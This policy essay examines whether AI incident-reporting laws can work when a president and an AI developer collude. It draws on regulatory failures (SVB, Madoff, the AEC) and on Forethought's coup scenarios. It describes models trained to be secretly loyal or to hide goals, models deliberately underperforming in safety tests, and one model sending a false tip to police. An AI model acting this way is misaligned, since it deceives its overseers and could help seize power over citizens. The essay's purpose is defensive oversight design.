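Regulators knew about many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed on 10 March 2023. The US Federal Reserve had 31 open supervisory findings against the bank, about three times the average for similar banks. Each finding required the bank to fix a weakness in how it managed its business or its risks.

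The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 by taking deposits from technology companies. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. On 10 March they asked for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank.

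In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. According to the review, supervisors found six problems in November 2021 with how the bank planned for a sudden loss of deposits, but they kept rating its liquidity as satisfactory. In May 2022 they criticised its board, risk management and internal auditing. That August they began preparing a formal agreement that would have required the bank to act, but they had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

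Lack of information was therefore a small part of the problem. The supervisors had access to the bank's records but did not understand how serious its weaknesses were, which is a form of incapacity. They also hesitated to use their powers. Staff told the review that since about 2018 they had felt pressure to ease the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Patrick McHenry, the Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, objected that much of the review seemed to justify what Democrats already wanted.

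The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, had urged Congress in 2015 to loosen the rules for banks of its size, and Congress did so three years later. Until the day the bank failed, he also sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, whose staff supervised it. Board members have no role in supervising banks, and no public evidence shows that he influenced how the staff supervised his.

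Depositors and shareholders could not see the 31 findings. Federal rules treat such findings as the government's property and forbid banks to disclose them without permission. The main reason is sound, since news of a serious finding could start a run on a bank that still has time to recover. But secrecy also protected the bank's managers from angry shareholders and the supervisors from questions about why they were waiting.

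Publishing the findings might not have saved the bank. Its public accounts already showed about $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds, nearly as much as its capital, yet most depositors stayed until the last week. California's financial regulator, which supervised the bank alongside the Federal Reserve, also received the findings, but it later admitted that it too had been slow to make the bank fix its problems.

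### Madoff and the SEC

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones and inventing the trades on client statements. He confessed in December 2008, when clients believed they had about $65 billion with him. Over the previous 16 years, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, had received six substantial complaints that raised serious doubts about his business. Its inspector general, David Kotz, explained in a 2009 report why the agency had not caught him.

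Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, sent the most detailed complaints. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and protect them with options, contracts that pay out when prices fall. Markopolos calculated that Madoff would have needed more of these options than existed on the exchange. He also pointed out that Madoff's returns barely fell in months when the market dropped sharply. An investigator could have checked both points independently.

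The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's firm but never confirmed his trades with an independent party. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the clearing house that records share ownership. He expected them to call and find that the trades did not exist, but nobody called. During an earlier examination, staff drafted a letter asking another body for trading records but decided not to send it because they thought reviewing the response would take too long.

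Like the Japanese ministry, the SEC had an informant, Markopolos, who could correct the false account it was getting from Madoff's business. It could also subpoena records, a power the Japanese officials said they were unsure they had. But it lacked staff who understood the alleged fraud. Many of the examiners were lawyers who knew little about trading, and some of their superiors did not take Markopolos seriously because he was neither an employee nor an investor. Madoff was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, and his reputation impressed junior staff.

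Kotz also looked for a shared interest between SEC staff and Madoff. An SEC official who had worked on one of the examinations later married Madoff's niece, but Kotz found no evidence that this or any other relationship had influenced the SEC's work. A regulator that ignores good evidence is therefore not necessarily protecting someone.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

In all these cases, officials who shared a company's interest mostly wanted it to keep operating. Japan's ministry wanted electricity, and the FAA may have wanted to protect an important exporter. Neither could have used a cracked reactor or a faulty flight-control system against a political opponent. They failed by acting slowly and treating the companies leniently. A government that wants an AI model for itself may instead respond to a report quickly, by demanding access to the model.

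Lenient regulators can also suffer after an accident. Japan abolished its nuclear regulator, NISA, after Fukushima, and Congress investigated the FAA after the 737 MAX crashes. An official who ignores a dangerous reactor gains little if it melts down, so even a captured regulator has some reason to prevent a disaster. But an official who helps a President use an AI model to spy on his rivals may gain influence if the spying succeeds, and it may cause no visible damage for investigators to find.

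Nuclear power is a partial exception, because the same science produces weapons. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became Japan's prime minister, argued in 2011 that the country should keep its reactors partly because they would let it build a bomb quickly. He was defending the nuclear programme as a whole, and there is no sign that NISA's inspectors were thinking about weapons when they dealt with TEPCO.

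The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is a much closer parallel to the AI case, because it made and tested nuclear weapons and was also responsible for telling Americans whether the tests were safe. After tests in Nevada in the spring of 1953, several thousand sheep died in the region. Some government veterinarians suspected fallout, but the AEC publicly ruled it out and blamed poor nutrition and other causes. In 1980, a House subcommittee concluded that the government had disregarded and suppressed evidence that radiation was harming sheep and people. The AEC had some of the world's best radiation experts and ample legal power to stop the tests, but it continued them because it wanted the weapons.

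## When a developer and a head of government act together

The Atomic Energy Commission wanted the weapons itself and did not need a company's help to hide the harm they caused. A notification duty is harder to make work when a head of government and a developer's chief executive both gain from keeping a capability secret.

Suppose a president expects to lose the next election, and the chief executive of an AI developer has an unreleased model that can break into almost any phone and plan a campaign better than any human adviser. The president wants to use the model against his opponents, and the chief executive wants permits for power stations, a large government contract and an end to an antitrust case. Each gets what he wants only if the president's rivals don't learn what the model can do. There is no public evidence that any president and developer have made such a deal.

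### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes where a partnership like this could lead. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They begin by noting that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. In October 1973, for example, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and Nixon had to find a third official to carry out the order.

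A government could remove this check by replacing its staff with AI systems that openly obey one leader. The leader could defend the change on the respectable grounds that he is the elected commander-in-chief and the country may be under threat. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that current American law might allow the army to program robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

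A chief executive whose company uses AI to do its research could also tell that AI to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until the company sold a compromised system to the army. Researchers have already trained models to conceal a goal until they can act on it. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that a company would struggle to build it into a major model without staff noticing.

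The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people have much stronger AI than anyone else and use it for hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design. In Forethought's example, a head of state cites national security to put all advanced AI development under one agency, and keeps the best model for himself. His party uses the model's advice to win landslide elections. He monitors the population and prosecutes opponents selectively. He also stages a cyberattack and blames it on a foreign power, which lets him claim emergency powers, and he eventually dissolves the legislature.

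Exclusive access would make the other two routes easier. A president could ask his private model which military systems would support him, and a chief executive could use his to hide a loyalty so well that outside auditors couldn't find it. All three routes require AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty also require governments to rely on AI in their most important institutions. Exclusive access is the nearest of the three because it can begin inside one company. Less than a year after Forethought published its report, Anthropic had a model with hacking abilities, Mythos Preview, that only its staff and a few others could use, though this was still nowhere near enough to take over a country.

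### Where the report stops

In the best case for a notification duty, a federal law would require developers to report any dangerous capability in an internal model within 14 days. The reports would go to an agency with 50 excellent engineers and the power to shut a model down.

The developer's chief executive files his report on time. He has already told the president about the model in private, so he loses nothing by reporting it to an agency the president controls, and he can later say that he obeyed the law.

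Suppose the report is also true and complete. Even honest engineers could write one that isn't, because a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in their tests, as Forethought points out. Suppose too that the agency's engineers understand the results within a day and advise the director to shut the model down, which she has the legal power to do.

The president then tells the director that the model belongs to a classified defence programme. He can dismiss her at will, so she closes the file. Any engineer who goes to a newspaper risks prison. The report meets four of the five conditions for restraining a developer but fails the last, because the recipient does not want to act.

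More engineers would only confirm sooner that the model works. The president could use a stronger shutdown power against a rival developer whose model was helping his opponents protect their phones.

Even if the developer and the president have no secret agreement, an honest report could start a plot by showing the president what the model can do. Forethought argues that many leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity.

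### The price of silence

Economists have studied when a supervisor will help a worker deceive their employer. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, final version 1986) analysed organisations with three levels: an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job was easier than the worker claimed. The worker would lose money if the owner saw this proof, so he may offer the supervisor a share of that money to hide the proof. Under a notification duty, the public is the owner, the recipient of the notification is the supervisor and the developer is the worker.

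A secret deal has its own costs, because neither side can ask a court to enforce it and they must find a payment that nobody will notice, such as a well-paid job in two years' time. *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations* (Tirole, 1992) includes these costs explicitly. The developer can buy an official's silence if its gain from secrecy, less the cost of the secret deal, exceeds what the official would gain by exposing it, such as a promotion, a legal reward or public admiration.

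A hypothetical example shows why extra recipients can help. Secrecy is worth 100 to the developer and the deal costs 30 to arrange, which leaves 70 to pay recipients for their silence. Each would demand at least 20, the reward for exposing the developer. Three recipients would cost 60, which is within the developer's budget, but a fourth would raise the total to 80, so the developer would have no reason to approach any of them. Raising each recipient's reward for exposure from 20 to 24 would work as well as adding a fourth recipient, because silencing three would then cost 72.

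The fixed cost of 30 is a simplification. According to *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004), the cost of a secret deal depends on how much is at stake and how the people involved feel about risk. It would probably also rise with the number of people keeping the secret. If each recipient after the first added 10 to the cost of the deal, the developer could afford only two recipients. Two would cost 80 (40 for the deal and 40 for silence), and three would cost 110.

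This protection disappears if an official shares the gain. Suppose secret use of the model is worth 50 to the president, who would earn only 20 in public approval by exposing it. He would give up as much as 30 to keep the secret, so the developer does not need to pay him, and he might offer the developer favours instead. Stix and colleagues suggested that companies could tell governments more about their internal models in return for energy and better security. That could be a sensible public bargain, but a president could use the same benefits to reward a company for withholding information from everyone else.

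Adding recipients also stops helping if they all answer to the president. If the president can dismiss anyone who speaks out and promote anyone who doesn't, speaking out may gain an official nothing or end her career. The developer then needs an understanding only with the president, even though on paper four agencies would still demand 80 for their silence.

Some officials would expose a plot even if they suffered greatly for it, and one such official among those who receive the reports could be enough to ruin it. A president who planned ahead would therefore put loyal people in those posts.

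The deal may also leave no evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish an agreement to misreport what a supervisor has found from an earlier agreement that he will stop looking. Under the second kind, an agency could accept a developer's summary and never ask for the test results. An investigator who later searched the agency's files would see that an official had seemed satisfied, but would find no suppressed warning.

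### How much several recipients help

Adding recipients looks very effective if each one is captured independently, meaning that it serves the developer or the president instead of the public. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer must report to three bodies and each has a 50% chance of being captured. The chance that all three are captured is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

If there is also a 30% chance that something captures all three at once, such as a president who controls their budgets, they fail independently only in the other 70% of cases. The chance that all three fail then rises from 12.5% to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.125, or about 39%.

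| Number of recipients | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 30% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 39% |
| 5 | 3% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% |

Part of the difference between the columns arises because the common cause also makes each body less reliable on its own. But if each body's overall chance of capture stays at 50%, all three still fail about 32% of the time. Adding recipients cannot bring that figure below 30%, because every new one is exposed to the same president.

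The most important fact about each recipient is therefore whom they depend on. Forethought wants developers to share what their models can do, who uses them, and for what. The recipients would be many of the developers' own employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. In the president's plot, the chief executive can dismiss the employees and the president can dismiss the officials. The auditors may depend on the developer for their next contract. The opposition's legislators are the only people on the list who clearly gain by exposing both men.

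Even legislators who know about a secret program may be unable to speak about it. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans under secret court orders, and some members of Congress knew. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the law, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. The public found out only when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked one of the orders in June 2013.

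### Giving a third party the same information

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed a remedy for capture that does not rely on officials policing one another. They noted that a regulator and a company that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, which makes reports more candid and enforcement cheaper, but the same closeness makes corruption easier. Governments can try to prevent corruption by rotating staff or limiting officials' discretion, but this also damages the useful cooperation.

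*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes keeping the close relationship between regulator and company but adding a public interest group, an arrangement it calls tripartism. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and be able to take the company to court if the regulator would not. For AI, the group might be a civil liberties organisation with technical staff. If it could publish the same facts the next day, the developer would gain little by rewarding an official for staying silent, and the official would risk more by keeping quiet.

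The group would not have to attend every meeting. In their earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), Ayres and Braithwaite describe an Australian consumer federation that had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. For some of the others, it asked for drafts and minutes instead. The standards body still warned it about important cases, because the federation would probably find out anyway and cause political trouble. This depended on the federation having other ways to find out, and the group might have none when a company uses a model only in-house.

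The third party can be captured too. A group that examines AI models may depend on developers for access, or its staff may hope to work for them. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, objects that they do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, so their proposals are unlikely to serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as purely theoretical and called for practical trials to find out where it holds.

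Part of their answer is to let other groups challenge one that has become too friendly with the company. They also discuss two ways of choosing the group. Political parties could name in their election programmes the organisations they would appoint, or citizens could receive vouchers to give to organisations they trusted. The first would be a poor choice here, because the president, having won the election, would appoint the group that needs to watch him. Vouchers would give him less control, though well-funded campaigns might influence how people used them.

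Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. The group's staff would probably need security clearances, which the US executive branch grants and can withdraw. Unless a law guaranteed the group's access, the president could shut it out by classifying the programme, just as he silenced the agency's director.

### Could such a plot succeed?

A plot to seize a country normally needs many people. A president and a developer's chief executive would need staff to run the data centre, maintain the model and carry out arrests, and any of them could refuse or reveal the plot. The two leaders also have reason to distrust each other. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project secretly makes the army's robots loyal to himself and uses them to surround the White House.

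Forethought replies that AI could do the work of most of these people. This is a forecast, and it is much less convincing for soldiers and police than for analysts and hackers. But to begin with, the president in this example needs only a few people to read his opponents' messages and use what they find, and a capable model could already make that much easier.

Armies are another obstacle. Davidson accepts on the AXRP podcast that established democracies have been very resistant to military coups and that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law. However, a minority can sometimes succeed. He cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and so join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters seize a radio station, announce that the army supports them, and count on everyone else's silence to make the claim look true.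 Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of 10% of an automated army if the other 90% did nothing. Nobody has tested this, and designers could train the other 90% to resist.

A president can also avoid confronting the army by removing the limits on his power one at a time. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Leaders who do this fill courts and legislatures with supporters, so the institutions that should resist them gradually come to support them.

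American courts have stopped presidents. Judge Lin ruled against the government over its treatment of Anthropic, but Anthropic knew what the government had done to it. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government had monitored them. A politician who does not know that a model has read her messages would have the same difficulty.

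She might find out eventually, since secrets involving many people tend to leak. Snowden's disclosure led to lawsuits, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the phone-records programme had gone beyond the law. By then it had run under secret court orders for about nine years, at an agency with thousands of employees. A plot that relied on AI for most of the work would involve fewer people who could leak it, and the president would need to keep it secret only until the election.

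## Ways to keep reporting useful when the recipient has an interest

Most proposals for improving AI incident reports would give officials more complete reports sooner. This helps if the officials want to restrain the developer. When the president wants the developer's model for himself, a reform helps only if it informs someone he does not control or shortens the time he can keep what was reported secret.

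### Copies to Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal reporting bill in June 2026. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists him as its only sponsor. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, but Moran could reintroduce it. He also co-chairs a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety. Lau and colleagues say the caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress.

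The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would have the Commerce Secretary decide which models could pose significant risks. Their developers would have seven days to report certain events and abilities, even if nobody had been hurt. These include a model's attempts to evade human oversight, theft of its weights, and abilities that could seriously help someone carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. If the Secretary's rules covered the phone-breaking model from the earlier example, the company would probably have to report it even if it used the model only in-house. A developer that broke the law could be fined up to $2 million a day.

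If a report showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have 48 hours to tell ten members of Congress: the Speaker, the House minority leader, both Senate party leaders and the chairs of six committees. The bill is less clear about other reports. Its 30-day deadline for telling Congress refers to a paragraph on supplemental reports, so on a literal reading the Secretary might never have to mention an initial report he considered less urgent.

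The bill leaves out the senior minority members of the six committees, so a party that controls both chambers supplies eight of the ten recipients. In January these would be eight Democrats, who would have good reason to expose a Republican president. If the president's own party controlled Congress, only two recipients would belong to the opposition.

The best objection is that Congress would depend on the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. The Secretary would judge whether a risk was imminent, and in the plot described earlier, he could decide that it was not. He would also only have to "inform" the ten leaders, not give them the report. According to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, the bill's purpose is to give the government "the information needed to act quickly", which assumes that the government will act in the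 public's interest.

Congress could fix this by making developers send each report directly to leaders of both parties. A developer's chief executive who had an informal agreement with the president would then have to inform the president's opponents, lie to them, or break the law by sending them nothing.

### What eight informed leaders can do

Congress has long experience of briefings limited to a few leaders. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* describes how these work for covert actions, operations in which the United States hides its role. The president must normally tell both intelligence committees before an operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, he may tell only the "Gang of Eight", made up of both parties' leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Each party holds four of the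 eight seats, whichever controls Congress, so the group is better balanced than Moran's list.

Congress created this option in 1980, after President Carter did not tell the intelligence committees about a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested telling a smaller group in such cases "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

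These leaders can do little with what they learn, which is a known weakness of such briefings. Representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 that they could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss a briefing with committee colleagues. A leader briefed about an AI model under these rules would struggle to tell whether its test results were alarming. The eight also cannot veto an operation. They can object privately and press their colleagues to withhold money, but the CIA can start an operation using a reserve fund that Congress has already filled. Supporters answer that secrecy protects lives and that a president will think carefully before ignoring leaders of both parties.

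The president can also withhold advance notice, though he must then inform the full committees afterwards. Officials sometimes disagree about which programmes qualify for a restricted briefing. In 2009 the Federation of American Scientists noted that Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, had told senators that neither a post-9/11 surveillance programme nor the CIA's detention programme was a covert action. He thought neither should have been subject to the Gang of Eight procedure.

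Congressional leaders who receive intelligence notifications stay silent partly by choice. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reports that the ban on telling committee colleagues seems to be more a convention than a legal requirement. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in its proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Few members have followed him, and their own chamber can still punish them. An AI reporting law could reduce the need for such defiance by giving the leaders security-cleared technical staff and an explicit right to inform their committees.

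### Secrecy that expires

In 2010 Congress put a time limit on Gang of Eight briefings. Within 180 days, the president must either let every member of the intelligence committees see what the eight saw or give them all a statement of why access must remain limited. The other members therefore learn that something is being kept from them even if the president refuses them access.

A similar rule for AI could require publication of each incident report after 180 days, without the technical details that would help an attacker. An official who ignored a serious warning would then know that the public would eventually find out. This would discourage neglect, as well as collusion that depends on lasting secrecy. There is little evidence of how well it would work, because the Congressional Research Service found the record of compliance with the Gang of Eight rules unclear.

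The delay may be too long to stop a president who needs secrecy only until an election. The next presidential election is on 7 November 2028, so any report filed after 11 May that year would still be secret on election day. A shorter delay would help, but would also give companies less time to fix dangerous flaws. Who can extend the deadline matters even more. A president who could extend it by citing national security could keep a report secret indefinitely. It would be safer for a court to hold a sealed copy and publish it on the due date unless a judge agreed to wait.

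Regular public counts of incident reports could reveal a problem earlier. The attorney general already gives four congressional committees figures on surveillance under the U.S. Code every six months, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes an *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities*. An AI agency could publish how many incident reports it received, how many it investigated, and how many led the developer to make a change. Developers would separately publish how many they had filed. If developers reported filing 14 and the agency reported receiving 11, legislators could ask what happened to the other three.

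Publishing these figures quarterly would take little effort and would not reveal how to exploit a flaw. But the figures would not show which reports mattered. An agency could investigate 13 trivial incidents, suppress a report of a serious one, and still appear diligent. If the developer and the agency colluded, both could leave the same report out of their totals.

### Limits on how officials use a report

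A developer may hesitate to report if officials can use what it says to prosecute it, cancel its contracts or block its sales. A law could let officials use a report to reduce the danger but forbid them from using it to punish the developer.

Moran's bill would bar some uses of a report against the developer that submits it. The report could not serve as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. But officials could use a report to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a national security risk when he restricted Anthropic's models in June, so this exception might allow a similar order based on a company's own report. The bill also does not mention purchasing, so the Pentagon could argue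 that declining to buy from a developer is neither regulation nor enforcement.

Congress could strengthen the wall by borrowing a rule from criminal law. When American prosecutors force a witness to testify in exchange for immunity, they must prove that any later case against the witness rests on independent evidence. Congress could similarly require the government to show a judge that it would have made an export or procurement decision without the developer's report. Moran's bill allows cases based on independent evidence, but does not specify who must prove that the evidence is independent.

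A different approach is to send reports to a body that does not punish anyone, as American pilots do with NASA. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies of reporting in other industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as an important design question. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill that would have NIST run a voluntary programme for AI flaws. NIST does not regulate AI developers, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricts their exports.

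The best objection to a wall is that some reports should lead to restrictions. Officials who learn that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen should not have to wait for a second source before acting. Moran himself has co-sponsored a bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). That power would be much less useful if the department could not act on incident reports. A wall therefore needs an exception for emergencies, ideally with quick review by a judge.

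These limits also protect the developer more than the public. Moran's bill would not stop an official who read about the phone-breaking model from asking to use it. If the developer agreed, neither would have reason to go to court. The limits might even help them by preventing a state attorney general from using the report against the company.

### Making reports more truthful

GovAI made seven recommendations after the Hugging Face breach. Besides covering near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, it wants governments to:

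- require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to identify which developer's agent was responsible;
- specify what data developers must keep;
- encourage early and candid reports by testing safe harbors;
- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Near-miss reporting would give officials a chance to act before anyone is hurt. The narrow version in Moran's bill covers serious events that were likely to happen and that only luck prevented, such as an attack that failed because the user lacked the skill to finish it. If the developer's safeguards had stopped the attack, the near-miss clause would not apply, though other parts of the bill might. This limit would spare officials many routine reports, but they would learn less about safeguards that were close to failing.

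A safe harbor addresses a developer's fear that candid reports will lead to a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues suggested strengthening voluntary reporting with something like a bond. Developers would pay money in advance and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith, so they would have something to lose by staying silent. But someone must decide what counts as good faith, and an agency that wanted fewer embarrassing reports could return the money to a company that filed vague ones.

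Independent investigation is more useful against a dishonest developer because it does not rely only on the developer's account. Unlike METR and Redwood's 18-day inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, a mandatory investigation could cover the whole period of an incident. Rules on preserving data would also make it harder for a company to delete relevant logs.

The main weakness is that someone has to appoint the investigators, and if the president can dismiss them, independence from the developer is not enough. In May 2025 President Trump removed the vice chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, an agency whose independence is meant to make its crash investigations credible. Congress's auditor, GAO, would be a safer choice because the president cannot dismiss its head. The FRONTIER Act would already have GAO report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent of developers,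 according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. GAO could investigate and publish, but it could not order a developer to stop. An investigation also begins only after someone notices an incident, and a chief executive's secret use of a model might produce no visible incident.

### Publishing what governments ask for

Developers could also report publicly on governments. A developer would disclose each request from officials for early access to a model, a delayed release, the exclusion of a customer, or the removal of a limit on use. These disclosures would reveal government pressure and appropriation, which ordinary incident reports do not.

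Telephone and internet companies already publish figures on secret surveillance orders. A company under a gag order cannot describe the surveillance orders it receives, but the U.S. Code lets it choose one of four ways to report how many it received.

| Frequency | What the company counts | Width of each band |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | Main types of order separately | 1,000 |
| Twice a year | Main types of order separately | 500 |
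| Twice a year | All types combined | 250 |
| Once a year | All types combined | 100 |

For example, Verizon reported receiving between 500 and 999 national security letters, a type of FBI demand for customer records, in the first half of 2021. The law also delays some of the figures. Companies that use the yearly option must wait at least a year after the reporting period ends before publishing. Under the two most detailed options, a company that receives its first surveillance order for a new product must leave that order out of its figures for 540 days, unless the product is an update of an existing public one. Companies can use a different format only if the government agrees.

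These bands suit companies that receive hundreds of orders, but would hide most of what matters in AI. Even with the narrowest band, OpenAI would report a single request to limit GPT-5.6 as "0–99", the same as 99 requests. AI developers should therefore publish the exact number of requests, along with the type of each request and the agency responsible. They could leave out the technical details where secrecy is necessary.

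Developers can sometimes disclose government restrictions publicly without a new law, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in June 2026. Their announcements made it possible for senators and experts to challenge the restrictions, but did not necessarily cause officials to lift them.

The strongest objection is that publication works only if the developer wants the public to know. An official can make a demand by phone instead of in writing, and a company seeking a large contract can call it a suggestion. The law would have to cover informal requests and let outside auditors check the company's records. Even then, the president could classify a request, and a chief executive who welcomed it would not object.

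### Triggers for concentrated power

The laws and bills discussed so far mostly require reports about what a model did or could do. To catch a chief executive who uses a model to gain political power, a law would also need to cover who controls the model and for what purpose. A law could turn Forethought's proposed disclosures about AI use, which include computing power, into specific triggers, with figures that legislators would have to choose:

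- fewer than 20 people have had access to the company's strongest model for more than 30 days;
- one person or small team uses more than 5% of the company's computing power to run models;
- someone changes the model so that it favours a particular person, party or company;
- someone uses a version without safeguards for work unrelated to research or testing.

The access trigger would have covered the chief executive and four researchers in the earlier example, even if the model had behaved perfectly. It would also produce false alarms, because companies have good security reasons to restrict dangerous models to a few people. A company could avoid the trigger by giving 20 employees access in name only, so the report should include how much each person uses the model.

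To detect changes to a model's loyalties, Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of its weights immediately after training. A mathematical function turns the weights into a short code, and the company stores copies of the code in several safe places. If anyone later changes even one weight, the function will almost certainly give a different code. An auditor can then tell that someone altered the model, but not why, and staff often alter models for legitimate research. The fingerprint also would not reveal a loyalty inserted during the original training. To find one, auditors would need to examine the training data, training code and logs as well as the finished model.

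Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. An employee might then not need to notice the plot. But an executive might use a version of the model with its safeguards removed. An alert could also be false, like the homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, so investigators should treat such alerts as leads to check.

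None of these triggers has a track record. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Secretary add new kinds of reportable event by regulation if they related to serious harm to national security or public safety. A Secretary could use this power to add concentrated access, but would be least likely to do so under a president who benefited from that access.

### Which designs survive the president's involvement

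The table ranks the designs from strongest to weakest if the president wants to use a developer's model against his opponents. Nobody has tested the designs in such a case, so the ranking is a judgment based on who controls each step.

| Design | If the developer is unwilling to help him | If its chief executive is helping him |
|---|---|---|
| Developer sends reports directly to leaders of both parties | Works well | Can work, because he must deceive them or break the law |
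| Power triggers, with outside auditors and copies to both parties | Works well | Can work if auditors see the access records |
| Investigation by GAO | Works once someone raises the alarm | Can work, but he may hide the evidence first |
| Publication of government requests | Works unless the president can classify them | Mostly fails |
| Secrecy that expires, with a copy held by a court | Works, perhaps too late | Fails if he never files the report |
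| Public counts | May give legislators a clue | Mostly fails |
| Near-miss reports and safe harbors | Mostly give the president better information | Fail |
| Limits on officials' use of reports | Help the developer resist in court | Fail, because nobody will sue |

Moran's bill as written would rank much lower than the first row, because developers' reports would reach Congress only through the Secretary. State officials who received direct copies could play a role similar to that of the opposition's leaders. The lower-ranked designs are still worth having, since many incidents will be accidents that an honest government wants to prevent. In ordinary years, safe harbors and near-miss reports may do more good than a rule meant to guard against a coup.

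Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects safeguards to help, partly because other powerful people will defend arrangements that give them information or influence. A law entitling opposition leaders to reports would give them both, so they would have reason to defend it.

Direct copies would also help an employee who discovered the plot. If the law required the opposition's leaders to get a copy and the chief executive had not sent one, the employee would have a clear violation to report. With the right legal protection, she could give the missing report to the people who should have received it.
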